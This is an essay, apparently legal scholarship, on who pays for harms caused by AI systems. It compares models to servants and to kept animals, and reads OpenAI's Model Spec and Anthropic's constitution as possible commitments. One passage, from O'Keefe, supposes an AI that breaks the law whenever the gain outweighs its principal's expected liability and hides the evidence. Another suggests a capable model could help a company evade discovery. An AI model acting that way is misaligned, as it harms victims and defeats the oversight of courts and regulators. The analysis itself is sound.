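*AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) compares AIs to servants, starting from the fact that an AI has no money. This makes it "judgment-proof", meaning that a victim would gain nothing by winning a case against it. The victim therefore needs a principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts, to pay. Lior argues that comparisons with products, animals or electronic persons all come back to the same three parties (agent, principal and victim), because each needs a human being or company to pay. She prefers the servant to other kinds of agent because a servant works under close control.

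In a later essay in *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues that an AI never acts outside the course of employment. A human servant goes home in the evening, but an AI exists only to carry out tasks, so it has no frolics and its principal answers for everything it does, even in pursuit of the wrong goal. Huberman would limit liability to harms that belong to the characteristic risks of deploying the machine. Hitting a pedestrian is clearly such a risk for a self-driving car, but killing someone with carbon monoxide by starting its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery may not be.

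Huberman also proposes that a machine in this arrangement be a "pure legal agent", able to create legal consequences for the company that deploys it but with no rights or duties of its own. Human agents owe their principals loyalty because their own interests might conflict with their principals'. Huberman thinks machines don't need such duties because they have no interests to restrain.

Other advocates are more selective. Glavaničová and Pascucci (2022), in *Vicarious liability*, would place liability on AI manufacturers and offer two versions, a narrow one that fits easily into existing law and a broader one that would require changing it. Diamantis (2023), in *Vicarious Liability for AI* (*Indiana Law Journal*), argues that any such scheme should produce good outcomes, have a realistic chance of adoption and encourage programming values such as explainability. Diamantis finds that most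 available schemes fail these criteria but is optimistic that a better one can be found.

In England the idea has met a more basic obstacle. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, final version July 2026) sets out the existing law on accidental harm for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel chaired by a senior judge. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the panel's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for the actions of an AI system as such, although employers are still liable for staff who use one. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* describes the draft's reasoning that the doctrine requires a tort by another person, and an AI is not a person. The statement does not bind judges, but an English claimant who wants to rely on Lior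 or Huberman would probably need new legislation.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version also discusses non-delegable duties, which a party still owes after handing the work to someone else. A hospital that owed its patients such a duty could not avoid liability by blaming its software supplier. Patients could therefore sue a solvent defendant without the law having to treat the software as an employee, but these duties exist only in certain relationships.

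### What counts as a wrong by a machine

Even if a machine could be a servant, courts would still need to determine when it had done wrong. A bakery owes nothing for an accident that its driver could not reasonably have avoided, so making companies pay for every harm their machines cause would go further than employers' liability does.

Huberman would compare the machine's behavior with that of a reasonable person. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits someone would count as negligent if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. No one has to examine the code or decide whether the car has intentions. Negligence law already judges people by their conduct rather than by how hard they tried.

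In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis proposes a statistical test instead. An AI is negligent if it causes injury more often than the average for all actors, human and AI, doing the same thing. Suppose people drive 900 million miles with 2 accidents per million, and AIs drive 100 million miles with 1 per million. The combined rate is 1,900 accidents in 1,000 million miles, or 1.9 per million, so a system with 1.5 per million passes. If AIs later drive 900 million miles and people 100 million, at the same accident rates, the combined rate drops to 1.1 and the same system fails. The standard therefore rises as AI improves.

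If a car with an excellent overall record runs a clearly visible stop sign, Huberman's test favors the victim and Diamantis's favors the company. For statements and commitments, Huberman's test is easier to use. A court can ask whether a competent airline clerk would have got the bereavement policy wrong, whereas Diamantis's test would require knowing how often clerks misstate refund rules, which nobody records. But Huberman's test gives little guidance where no human does comparable work, such as holding a million conversations at once.

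Mukherjee and Chang would keep human fault at the center of liability. They propose using a system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it, with its pursuit of goals indicating their intent, its predictions their foresight, and its safety design the care they took. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that the law needs to find that the machine itself did wrong. Herbosch sees AI agents as largely like other products and suggests that courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This approach would suit a car better than a chatbot; the Hangzhou court, for example, classed a general assistant as a service and refused to apply product liability.

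### Which company is the employer

A bakery driver has one employer, but a hospital's chatbot may run one company's model inside a second company's software, follow the hospital's instructions, and answer a patient's questions. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that agency law can't simply be transferred to such arrangements, because everyone involved steers the model and none of them has its undivided loyalty.

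Lior would hold liable whoever has the greatest capacity to monitor and guide the system. She expects this to be the developer while a technology is new and more often the operator or owner once it is widespread. If several companies share control, she would make each liable for the whole loss and let them divide it among themselves. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, asks whether a corporation has substantial control over an algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. Both the hospital and the developer might meet this test. Huberman treats the choice between users and makers as an open policy question.

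Control over how the work is done weighs against holding the user liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains that a person who sets only the goal and lets someone else choose the means has hired a contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The paper concludes that if an AI chooses harmful means on its own, liability should fall on the developer or deployer that left it free to do so, and not automatically on the user.

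Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that, under the law of negligence in England, a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce also holds that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Both statements apply to a general-purpose model that acts with little supervision, the first favouring liability and the second limiting it.

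Whether an AI counts as an employee can greatly change how much money an injured patient recovers. Suppose a jury puts a patient's loss at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the AI, 20% to the hospital and 30% to the patient. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) explains that the AI's whole share passes to the hospital if the AI counts as the hospital's employee. The hospital then pays $700,000. If the patient has to absorb the AI's share instead, the hospital pays $200,000.

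### A servant that cannot be sued or scared

An employee is liable too, so the victim can sue the driver as well as the bakery, and the bakery can in principle recover what it paid from the driver. In *Romford Ice v Lister* (1957), an English case unrelated to the boarding house, a truck driver had to repay what his employer's insurers had paid out after he backed into his own father. If an AI takes the driver's place, neither the victim nor the employer can claim against it. The employer can seek repayment only from its suppliers, so a hospital that wants to recover from a developer should put that in their contract.

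A model does not fear being fired or sued, and *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that liability cannot discipline models directly. Liability therefore has to deter the developer. This limitation is less serious than it sounds because a developer has more control over its model than any employer has over a human servant, even if training remains imprecise. Employers worry about how their drivers behave when nobody is watching because they cannot change the drivers' characters, whereas a developer can retrain a model or quickly withdraw it everywhere.

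*Law-Following AI 4* (O'Keefe 2022) argues against relying on the principal's liability to keep an AI within the law. An AI that faithfully serves its principal would treat that liability as a cost, and would break the law whenever the gain exceeded the expected judgment, much as a developer might weigh a fine against the savings from a secret breach. It could also hide the evidence, which would make a judgment less likely and the violation more attractive. If the AI itself had to obey the law, it would gain nothing by hiding a violation, because it would still have broken the law.

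O'Keefe adds that scholars disagree about whether the doctrine applies to AI, and that it would leave an AI under fewer constraints than a human agent, who is personally liable. The argument O'Keefe considers decisive is that an AI able to estimate its principal's liability must already be able to judge whether an act is illegal. Making the AI act on that judgment would be simpler than having it work out what the illegality would cost its principal.

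Ayres and Balkin (2024) take the opposite approach. They regard AI systems as risky agents without intentions, and so would hold the people and organizations behind them to reasonable care in design, training and use, including the decision to use AI in the first place. This answers part of O'Keefe's case. Liability can lead a company to train a model differently or not to sell it, even if the model itself never takes liability into account. A legal duty on the AI is also only as effective as the training that makes the AI follow it, and somebody needs a reason to pay for that training. O'Keefe accepts that giving principals an incentive to constrain their AIs seems important.

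The concealment argument still holds despite these replies. A company that wants to avoid paying damages also has some incentive to avoid discovery, and a capable model could help it do so. But vicarious liability and law-following AI are more compatible than O'Keefe's title, which advises against relying on vicarious liability, might suggest. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), advocates of law-following AI want such systems to be "legal actors" that have duties without being persons. Legislators could choose to treat a breach of one of those duties as the wrong by a servant that employers' liability requires and that is otherwise missing when the servant is an AI.

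### A specification as a job description

Many developers publish a model specification, or spec, describing how their models should behave. A spec is like a job description combined with a staff handbook, so a court might use it to decide what the model's job was.

The *Lockhart* rule suggests that a spec would extend a developer's liability more easily than limit it. If the spec presents the model as able to help with medical questions, a court could reasonably treat bad medical answers as a risk of the job. A further provision that the model must never recommend a dangerous dose is an instruction about how to do the job, like the railway's order about cars. A developer could limit its liability only by narrowing the job, for example by offering a model solely for scheduling appointments and building it to refuse everything else. That option has little appeal to a company selling a general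 assistant.

A court could also use the spec to decide whether the model had behaved wrongly. A bakery's rule that drivers must stay ten miles per hour below the speed limit is useful evidence of what the bakery thought safe, but a driver who breaks it is not automatically negligent. Courts should treat specs the same way. If every departure from a spec counted as a tort, developers would have good reason to publish shorter and vaguer specs. If compliance were a complete defense, developers would be writing their own standard of care.

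### A payment is not a kept promise

Employers' liability would have made little difference to the chatbot rulings. Moffatt could have argued that the chatbot was a careless clerk whose employer must pay, and would have recovered the same $650.88. The Hangzhou user's claim to 100,000 yuan would still have failed, because failing to pay an offered sum is not a tort. Whether a servant's promise binds the master depends on the separate rules of authority, including apparent authority.

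A deeper problem is that employers' liability does not fit the promises that matter most to a developer's customers. Suppose a developer tells a hospital that it will keep a model snapshot running through 2028, then shuts it down in 2027. The developer, who is in the employer's position, broke the promise itself. There is no servant's wrong for it to answer for, so the hospital has to rely on whatever the developer itself undertook. The same is true if the developer retrains a model until it no longer behaves as advertised.

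Even where the doctrine applies, it usually provides money after the harm. It gives the victim none of the authority over the other party's conduct that, according to Owens, a promise gives the person who receives it. The cyclist never had any say over the bakery's deliveries and gains only a claim for the injury.

That claim is worth no more than the principal can pay. A small company that builds an agent on a rented model may be nearly as judgment-proof as the agent, and a large one can put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. The subsidiary's capital then limits what the victim can recover, like a *peculium*. Lior's proposal to make several principals liable for the whole loss helps. If a patient is owed $2 million and the software company can pay only $200,000, the hospital or the developer has to cover the other $1.8 million, provided the court counts it as a principal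 too.

Insurance can also fill the gap. Lior notes that companies such as Munich Re and Vouch insure against AI risks, and she expects insurers to charge careful customers lower premiums once they have enough data on losses. She also warns of moral hazard, the tendency of insured companies to take less care because someone else will pay.

Liability insurance may also fail to cover broken promises. It typically covers accidents and excludes harm that the customer intended, and it often excludes obligations that the customer took on by contract. It may well pay when a model gives a patient the wrong dose. It will probably not pay when a developer decides that an old snapshot it had promised to keep running costs too much, though a promisee most wants protection against that kind of change of mind. Money that the developer had placed with a third party in advance, and could not withdraw, would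 protect the hospital better.

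## Owners' liability for animals as a model

Someone who keeps a dangerous animal can owe compensation for an injury even though neither the keeper nor the animal did anything wrong. The victim must prove what the animal did, who kept it and, for some animals, what the keeper knew, but not that the animal behaved unreasonably. By contrast, an employer's liability for an employee's acts requires a wrong by the employee, which an AI may be legally unable to commit.

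### From a goring ox to a circus elephant

In chapter 21 of the Book of Exodus, an owner's liability for his ox already depends on what he knew. If an ox gores someone to death, the community stones the ox but its owner goes free. If the ox was in the habit of goring and the owner ignored a warning to pen it in, he must die too, unless he can pay a ransom for his life. The penalty is milder if the ox kills another man's ox. The two owners sell the live ox and split the money and the carcass, but an owner who knew that his ox gored must replace the dead animal and gets the carcass. If a live ox is worth 100 shekels and a carcass 20, each owner loses 40 shekels when the goring ox had no known habit of it, and the owner who knew bears the whole loss of 80.

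Under Roman law, the owner of an animal that did damage could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal. If a mule worth 500 sesterces did 2,000 of damage, its owner would surrender it, so the animal's value limited his loss. The option to surrender would not suit AI, because a developer that handed over a copy of a model's weights would still have the model, and the victim would have something useless or dangerous.

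The modern English rule comes from *May v Burdett* (1846), which concerned a bite by a pet monkey. The victim had not alleged that the owner was careless, and Lord Denman held that this did not matter. *Popplewell v. Pierce* (Massachusetts, 1852) quotes his explanation that the essence of the claim was "the keeping the animal after knowledge of its mischievous propensities". In *Kelly v. Tilton* (1866), a New York court drew the conclusion that an owner who knows that a dog bites has no defense in having kept it securely.

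Lawyers called this rule *scienter*, Latin for "knowingly". *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) explains that courts conclusively presumed that the keeper of a wild animal knew it was dangerous, but a person harmed by a domestic animal had to prove that its keeper knew. The classification could decide a case, as in *McQuaker v Goddard* (1940), where a camel at the zoo in Regent's Park crushed the hand of a visitor who was feeding it apples. The court classed camels as domestic because they carry loads for people all over the world. The zoo did not know that this one was dangerous, so the visitor lost.

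Training an individual animal did not change its class. In *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), someone brought a dog into a funfair booth against the rules. The dog irritated a tame Burmese elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured a woman. The circus had to pay, and according to the study site Casebriefs, it made no difference that the elephants were trained or that this one had not acted viciously.

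### The rules today

In England, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced *scienter*. A keeper is strictly liable for any damage by an animal of a dangerous species. For other animals, the victim must establish three things:

1. The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if it happened.
2. That likelihood came from characteristics that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
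3. The keeper knew of those characteristics, or an employee in charge of the animal did.

The second condition divided the House of Lords in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in 1996, something frightened three horses in a Devon field. They broke through two fences and ran about a mile to a main road, where one hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge rejected the claim that the owners had fenced the field badly. The owners argued that their horses had no unusual characteristic, because horses normally bolt when terrified. The Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two, because horses behave this way only in particular circumstances. *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act*, by the law firm Thompsons, reports a later ruling that a keeper need only know how horses in general behave, and need not have seen the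 same horse do it before.

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American judge-made law, also makes keepers strictly liable for dangerous tendencies they knew or should have known about. It adds that the keeper of an ordinary animal can be liable for negligence. New York rejected the negligence rule in 2006, in a case where a bull attacked a carpenter in a dairy barn and nobody had warned him it was loose. For almost two decades afterward, New Yorkers injured by a domestic animal could usually recover damages from its owner only by proving that the owner knew or should have known of its dangerous tendency.

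The New York Court of Appeals changed this in *Flanders v Goodfellow* (2025). Rebecca Flanders was delivering a package when a dog slipped past its owner and bit her shoulder, which needed several operations. The owner testified that he had never seen the dog growl. Two other postal workers swore that it regularly snarled and tried to bite them through the windows, loudly enough for anyone at home to notice. The lower courts dismissed both her claims, but the Court of Appeals revived them. It held that growling and snapping can reveal a dangerous tendency even if the dog has never bitten anyone, and that a jury could find that the owners should have known. It also allowed her to sue for negligence, which some 36 states already permitted in such cases.

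### Is a frontier model a tiger or a dog?

A language model resembles an animal in the ways that matter to these rules. Training shapes its behavior without fully controlling it. Nobody can sensibly blame it or rely on its promise to behave, so the law has to hold its keeper responsible. A developer could not excuse itself by arguing that safety training had tamed its model, or that a stranger had provoked it with a manipulative prompt, because it would be in much the same position as the circus.

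It is harder to say which kind of animal a model resembles. Under the *Animals Act*, a species is dangerous if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Islands and if either its adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do is likely to be severe. An ordinary chat assistant is common in homes and offices, and most of its mistakes are trivial, so it is closer to a dog. Other models look more like tigers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A model with that ability, available only to selected security teams, would be uncommon in daily life and capable of severe damage.

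But if its developer sold it widely, the model would become "commonly domesticated" and escape the stricter rule without becoming any safer. A legislature that copied the Act for AI should therefore drop the first condition and keep the second. It would also have to define what counts as a species of AI model. Courts could draw on centuries of experience with camels, but a new model has no such history, and its abilities may differ greatly from its predecessor's.

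Lior thinks the line between wild and domestic is arbitrary for AI, apart from easy cases such as autonomous weapons. Developers have programmed and trained every system, so in a technological sense they have domesticated them all. She adds that the line matters little because both categories lead to strict liability. But the distinction determines whether the victim has to prove what the keeper knew, and the zoo visitor lost for lack of that proof.

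### Test results as knowledge

Developers of domestic-type models often publish system cards, which are evidence of what they knew. A system card is a report, released with a new model, that describes the developer's tests and the behavior the tests revealed.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated conversations with users who express paranoid beliefs. The developer reports in its system card that the model endorsed those beliefs in 12 conversations, and releases the model anyway. A man then tells the model that his neighbors are poisoning his water. The model agrees with him for several weeks, he stops drinking enough, and his hospital treatment costs $40,000.

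The *Animals Act* covers only animals, but a similar statute for AI would probably make the developer pay. The developer is the keeper because it owns the model and runs it on its own servers. The Act's definition of damage includes harm to a person's physical or mental condition, and such harm is likely to be severe. The behavior appears in particular circumstances, namely conversations with people who have paranoid beliefs. The system card proves that the developer knew. Even if the developer had kept the results private, what the employees who tested the model knew should still count as the developer's own knowledge. Mulheron notes that under the old *scienter* rule, a nine-year-old girl's knowledge about an animal was enough to make her father liable.

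The man would not have to show that 12 endorsements in 1,000 were too many or that a careful developer would have delayed the release. The developer could argue that the man had voluntarily accepted the risk, which is a defense under the Act. This defense would be weak if he had never seen the system card, and a person with a delusion is in a poor position to accept the risk that a chatbot will confirm it.

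New York's rule supports the same conclusion. The 12 simulated endorsements are like the dog's lunges at the window, which had hurt nobody but showed what might happen without the glass. But the injury must result from the tendency the keeper knew about. If the same model had recommended a fatal dose of a medicine, the results on paranoia would do little to show that the developer knew of that tendency. As with foreseeability, a court would have to decide how specific the developer's knowledge must be.

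In a negligence case, the same document could help either side, because it shows both that the developer knew of the danger and that it had looked for problems. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI has cited its published safety scorecard in court as evidence of thorough testing.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison between chatbots and animals works best for physical and psychological harm. The law of animals deals mainly with injuries and damaged property, whereas many complaints about chatbots concern false statements that cost people money. A rule about dangerous tendencies would have given Jake Moffatt, who overpaid for his flights, nothing that the law of misrepresentation did not already give him.

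Models can also follow written rules, which no animal can. This has limited effect on strict liability, because a system prompt that forbids dangerous advice is a precaution like a fence, and the owners of the horses were liable despite having two fences. But a developer that can tell a model in writing how to behave can also tell the public how it will behave, which dog owners cannot really do.

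Scale is a more serious difficulty. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000. A dog with the same odds of biting each person it met would probably never bite anyone, even if it met ten people a day for ten years, or 36,500 in all. A model that holds 10 million conversations a day would do the dangerous thing about 100 times daily, and a test of 3,000 conversations would have only about a 3% chance of catching it. The old saying that every dog gets one free bite is tolerable for a single dog, but a rule that excused a developer until the first report arrived could leave many people injured on the first day. Reports would soon arrive, though, and after that the developer could hardly deny knowing about the danger.

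Lior's remaining objection is that animals have their own needs and exist without human design, while people build AI for human purposes. She therefore considers a servant the better comparison. But people also breed and train guard dogs for human purposes, and a developer has more influence over its model than an owner has over a dog, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible for more.

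### Does liability reward ignorance?

If published test results can prove that a developer knew of a risk, the developer may prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan argues that liability generally creates this incentive. A company that investigates its product can cite its diligence in court, but its records may also help victims prove what caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of toxic substances have long faced this incentive. Ramakrishnan considers it especially worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover risks that few outsiders can study.

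The animal rules show how much depends on the way the law treats knowledge. Suppose a tendency would cause $50 million of harm, a test costing $1 million would reveal it, and removing it would cost $20 million. If only actual knowledge creates liability, a developer that never tests pays nothing, while one that tests and fixes the problem spends $21 million. Under the rule for wild animals, the developer owes the $50 million whether it knew or not, so testing and fixing saves it $29 million. If the developer thinks there is only a probability *q* that the tendency exists, testing is worthwhile when

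1 + 20*q* < 50*q*,

which means when *q* is greater than 1/30, or about 3%.

The New York Court of Appeals made a similar point about dogs when it criticized its own earlier rule for giving owners little reason to learn about their animals' tendencies. That rule already covered owners who should have known about those tendencies, but negligence liability gives owners more reason to find out, because taking reasonable care sometimes requires checking.

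Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Punitive damages would still depend on what the company knew, and evidence that a model caused harm would become even more costly to its developer. A developer might therefore publish a model's weights for anyone to download, because without the developer's logs, victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker had used. Copying the *Animals Act*'s definition of a keeper would make this worse. Someone who turns a tiger loose remains its keeper until another person takes possession of it, but anyone who downloads published weights takes possession of a copy immediately, so the developer could stop being that copy's keeper.

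Very large harms weaken strict liability further. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. Spending $10 million on precautions would reduce the chance of this to 1%, and spending $50 million would reduce it to 0.5%. The extra $40 million would reduce the expected harm by 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion. But the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss would fall by just 0.5% × $5 billion = $25 million. A strictly liable developer that cared only about money would therefore choose the cheaper precautions. Under negligence, it would have another reason to pay for the better ones, because they might persuade a jury that it had been careful.

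A rule based on what the developer should have known avoids the worst problems of both approaches. Developers that choose not to test get less protection, so those that test and publish the results add less to their liability. But a victim must show what reasonable testing would have found, and few independent experts can say. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide. Legislators could also impose extra penalties on developers that harm someone after failing to investigate or disclose the danger. Ramakrishnan still doubts that such changes would be enough and wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs.

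The strength of the effect among AI developers is uncertain, since Ramakrishnan infers it from their incentives and from other industries. Developers do publish unflattering results, whether out of conscience, for their reputation or because regulators expect it. But a victim's lawyer will find a published result more easily than a private one, so legislators who want disclosure should require it rather than rely on liability to produce it.

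### Payment without an undertaking

Strict liability for animals lets people keep tigers if they pay for any damage the animals do. Like employers' liability, it gives neighbors a claim after an injury but no say in what the keeper does. The keeper may retrain the animal, sell it or have it put down without consulting the neighbors.

A developer would be equally free to replace a hospital's snapshot, and would owe nothing under these rules if nobody was hurt. A hospital that wants to know how the model will behave next year needs an explicit commitment from the developer. Developers' published specifications are the fullest descriptions they have given of how they intend their models to behave.

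## OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution read as commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, each publish a long document about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both deal mainly with the model's conduct, so most of each document describes what the company intends. A few passages cover the company's own conduct, and those are much closer to promises.

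### What OpenAI undertakes

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule, such as the ban on sexual content involving minors, during a conversation. Even an implicit request can override a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has allowed it to swear. Much of the document consists of defaults that users and deployers (whom OpenAI calls "developers") can override. So even if OpenAI's models followed the spec perfectly, a hospital's patients could not learn from it how the hospital's chatbot would treat them.

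The Model Spec's clearest commitments come near the beginning, in a short passage of "red-line principles" that OpenAI says it is "committed to upholding" wherever it deploys its models. One is that nobody should ever use the models to help create weapons of mass destruction or carry out mass surveillance. Another is that OpenAI "will not allow" their use for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic life. A second group of principles covers only the products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages deployers to follow these principles but does not require it, so the hospital's patients could not rely on them.

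OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) singles out one of these undertakings as a public commitment: in its own products, the company will never use system messages (the instructions OpenAI itself adds to a conversation) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. This is a good candidate for a promise because OpenAI's staff can keep it by not writing such messages, without any advance in training.

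The commitment is narrower than it first looks because the red-line passage makes an exception where OpenAI adapts a product to comply with local law, and the word "intentionally" excludes accidents and the actions of rogue employees. Alan Chan recounts in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organization GovAI, that an unauthorized change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. If xAI had made the same promise as OpenAI, it could have replied that it did not intend this. Breaches would also be hard to spot because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users may not know what the system messages contain or even that they exist.

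OpenAI also describes its "No other objectives" rule as containing a commitment. In the 2025 text, the rule bars the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and in the acceptable answer the model points out that the free plan may be enough. The March account adds a commitment about the company's own aims, which is to optimize responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue or for time in the app that does the user no good. A pushy answer would show that the model had failed, but proving that OpenAI had broken its commitment would take evidence of what its staff were trying to achieve in training, which normally only insiders have.

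OpenAI can withdraw any of this on its own. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lacked the red lines that now appear between the overview and the general principles. OpenAI added them within the next six months and could delete them as easily. It has kept them so far. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the red lines in the October 29, 2026 revision unchanged from the previous version.

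Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling side effects, such as deleted files or unwanted purchases, from the root level to the user level. Users can now explicitly override this rule, which nobody could do before. Mowshowitz consulted Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, and its answer was that the change made no practical difference because of what users could already authorize. That may be right, but a customer who had relied on the rule being impossible to override had no say in the change.

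### What Anthropic undertakes

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* begins by describing itself as an account of the company's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior". Anthropic also calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, a legal-sounding phrase that only ranks the constitution above the company's other guidance. Anthropic says it aims to keep that guidance and its training consistent with the constitution, but warns that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

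Anthropic does make a commitment in the same preface, where it writes that it will be open, for example in its system cards, about how Claude's behavior departs from Anthropic's intentions. Anthropic can keep this commitment because it decides what goes into a system card, and it would break it by concealing a departure it knew about. But the commitment has no deadline and no threshold for which departures matter. A court that found Substack's "we respond to all complaints" too vague to enforce would probably find this too vague as well.

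The constitution also covers only the mainline Claude models that Anthropic offers to the general public. Anthropic notes that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it, and commits only to keep evaluating how best to ensure that those models meet the constitution's core objectives. The January edition, *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), has the same limit. A hospital that bought a specialized medical model would have to ask which parts apply.

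Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read, whereas OpenAI describes humans as the Model Spec's primary audience. The intended audience affects who could make a claim based on each document. A customer who reads a text written to shape a model is a little like someone who overhears an employer briefing the staff, which doesn't normally give the listener any rights. The preface, however, plainly addresses people, so under Atiyah's test a reader could reasonably treat "we will be open" as meant for the public.

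The two documents also differ in how easily an outsider could detect a departure from them. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can usually agree on whether a model refused a request, but they may have a harder time agreeing on whether it showed good character.

| Company | Passage | Kind | What would break it |
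|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model does not pursue revenue for OpenAI | Intended behavior | Nothing; a pushy answer shows a gap |
| OpenAI | No system messages that intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT | Undertaking | An instruction that staff wrote to slant answers |
| OpenAI | Further transparency when it adapts model behavior significantly | Undertaking | A significant change that it hides |
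| OpenAI | Responses optimized for users' benefit, not revenue | Undertaking about aims | Training that deliberately rewards sales |
| Anthropic | Claude avoids drastic or irreversible actions | Intended behavior | Nothing; such an action shows a gap |
| Anthropic | All other guidance and training consistent with the constitution | Aim | Nothing, if the company sincerely tries |
| Anthropic | Openness about gaps between intentions and behavior | Undertaking | A known gap that it conceals |

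### A target up to three months ahead

In the March account, OpenAI explains that the Model Spec is partly a description of how its models behave and partly a target, not a claim that they already follow it perfectly. The company usually aims to write it zero to three months ahead of the present. OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of the Spec.

1. Training may lag behind an update to the document.
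2. Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it.
3. Training can never cover every situation, and some rare ones appear only when very many people use a model.
4. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave unexpectedly somewhere new.

Only the first problem, the usual lag of up to three months, goes away with time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" was added on August 18. If a current model still did not follow that section in December, the lag would no longer explain it, but OpenAI could cite any of the other three reasons. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement, made with the October revision, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The version of a year earlier included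 the same statement. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models absorb the principles.

These reservations are to OpenAI's credit, because a claim that the model always follows the rules would be false. But they also mean that a model breaking a rule doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its word, which leaves open what the company can be held to.

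OpenAI owes the public honesty about its intentions. It wrote in 2025 that the public document may omit details but is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". This is a factual claim about the company's plans, so if its staff were secretly training ChatGPT to favor a business partner's products, the claim would be false even before the model recommended anything. A whistleblower or a lawsuit could reveal the evidence.

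OpenAI also says that when training accidentally teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug and works "to adjust behavior or the Model Spec" until they agree. This matters to customers because if a hospital reports a discrepancy, OpenAI may either retrain the model or rewrite the rule to match what the model already does.

Finally, readers get notice of changes. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain the company because it has to make any change explicit. It keeps a changelog, and anyone can compare versions, as Mowshowitz did. The family suing OpenAI in the Raine case cites earlier revisions as evidence against the company. But people who rely on a rule need notice before it changes, which a changelog doesn't give them.

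### Measuring adherence

Whether a model follows its spec is a factual question, and OpenAI has published its own attempts to answer it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from early 2025, reported that on a set of difficult prompts, OpenAI's models adhered to the spec significantly better than its best system of the previous May. OpenAI cautioned that policy changes might explain some of the difference, but believed that better alignment explained most of it.

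The newer Model Spec Evals, which OpenAI released with the March 2026 account, cover the document more systematically. Their scenarios test as many of its assertions as possible, with a few representative examples for each. OpenAI charted successive models' compliance with each section and concluded that the improvement over time was real and broad. It again noted that judging older models by more recent policies slightly distorted the results.

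Under the 2025 text of "No other objectives", a model should follow the specific version of the Model Spec that OpenAI trained it on and ignore earlier and later ones. To measure an older model fairly, evaluators therefore need the version it was trained on. A hospital that keeps using an older model would also need to know which version that was, since the current one may describe different behavior.

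A few test scenarios per rule can show which rules a model often breaks, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. If a model breaks a rule once in 1,000 relevant conversations, five scenarios have only about a 0.5% chance of catching it. A tester would need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 1,000. OpenAI supplements these tests with more targeted ones on subjects such as truthfulness and safety.

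*SpecEval*, an independent study by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), tested whether 16 models from six developers followed their developers' published guidelines. It generated prompts to elicit the behavior described in each of more than 100 statements from those guidelines, then had an AI model from the tested model's developer judge each response. The study's minimum standard was that a model should satisfy its developer's rules when judged by that developer's own model. It found gaps in consistency of up to 20%.

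The choice of judge makes these failures hard to dismiss, since a developer can't easily complain that a rival's model misread its rules. But the same choice may have caused the study to miss some failures, because if a model and its judge misinterpret a rule in the same way, the judge will approve answers that a careful human reader would reject. The prompts also deliberately targeted each behavior, so a 20% gap does not mean that one in five ordinary conversations breaks the rules.

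### Ten thousand breaches a day

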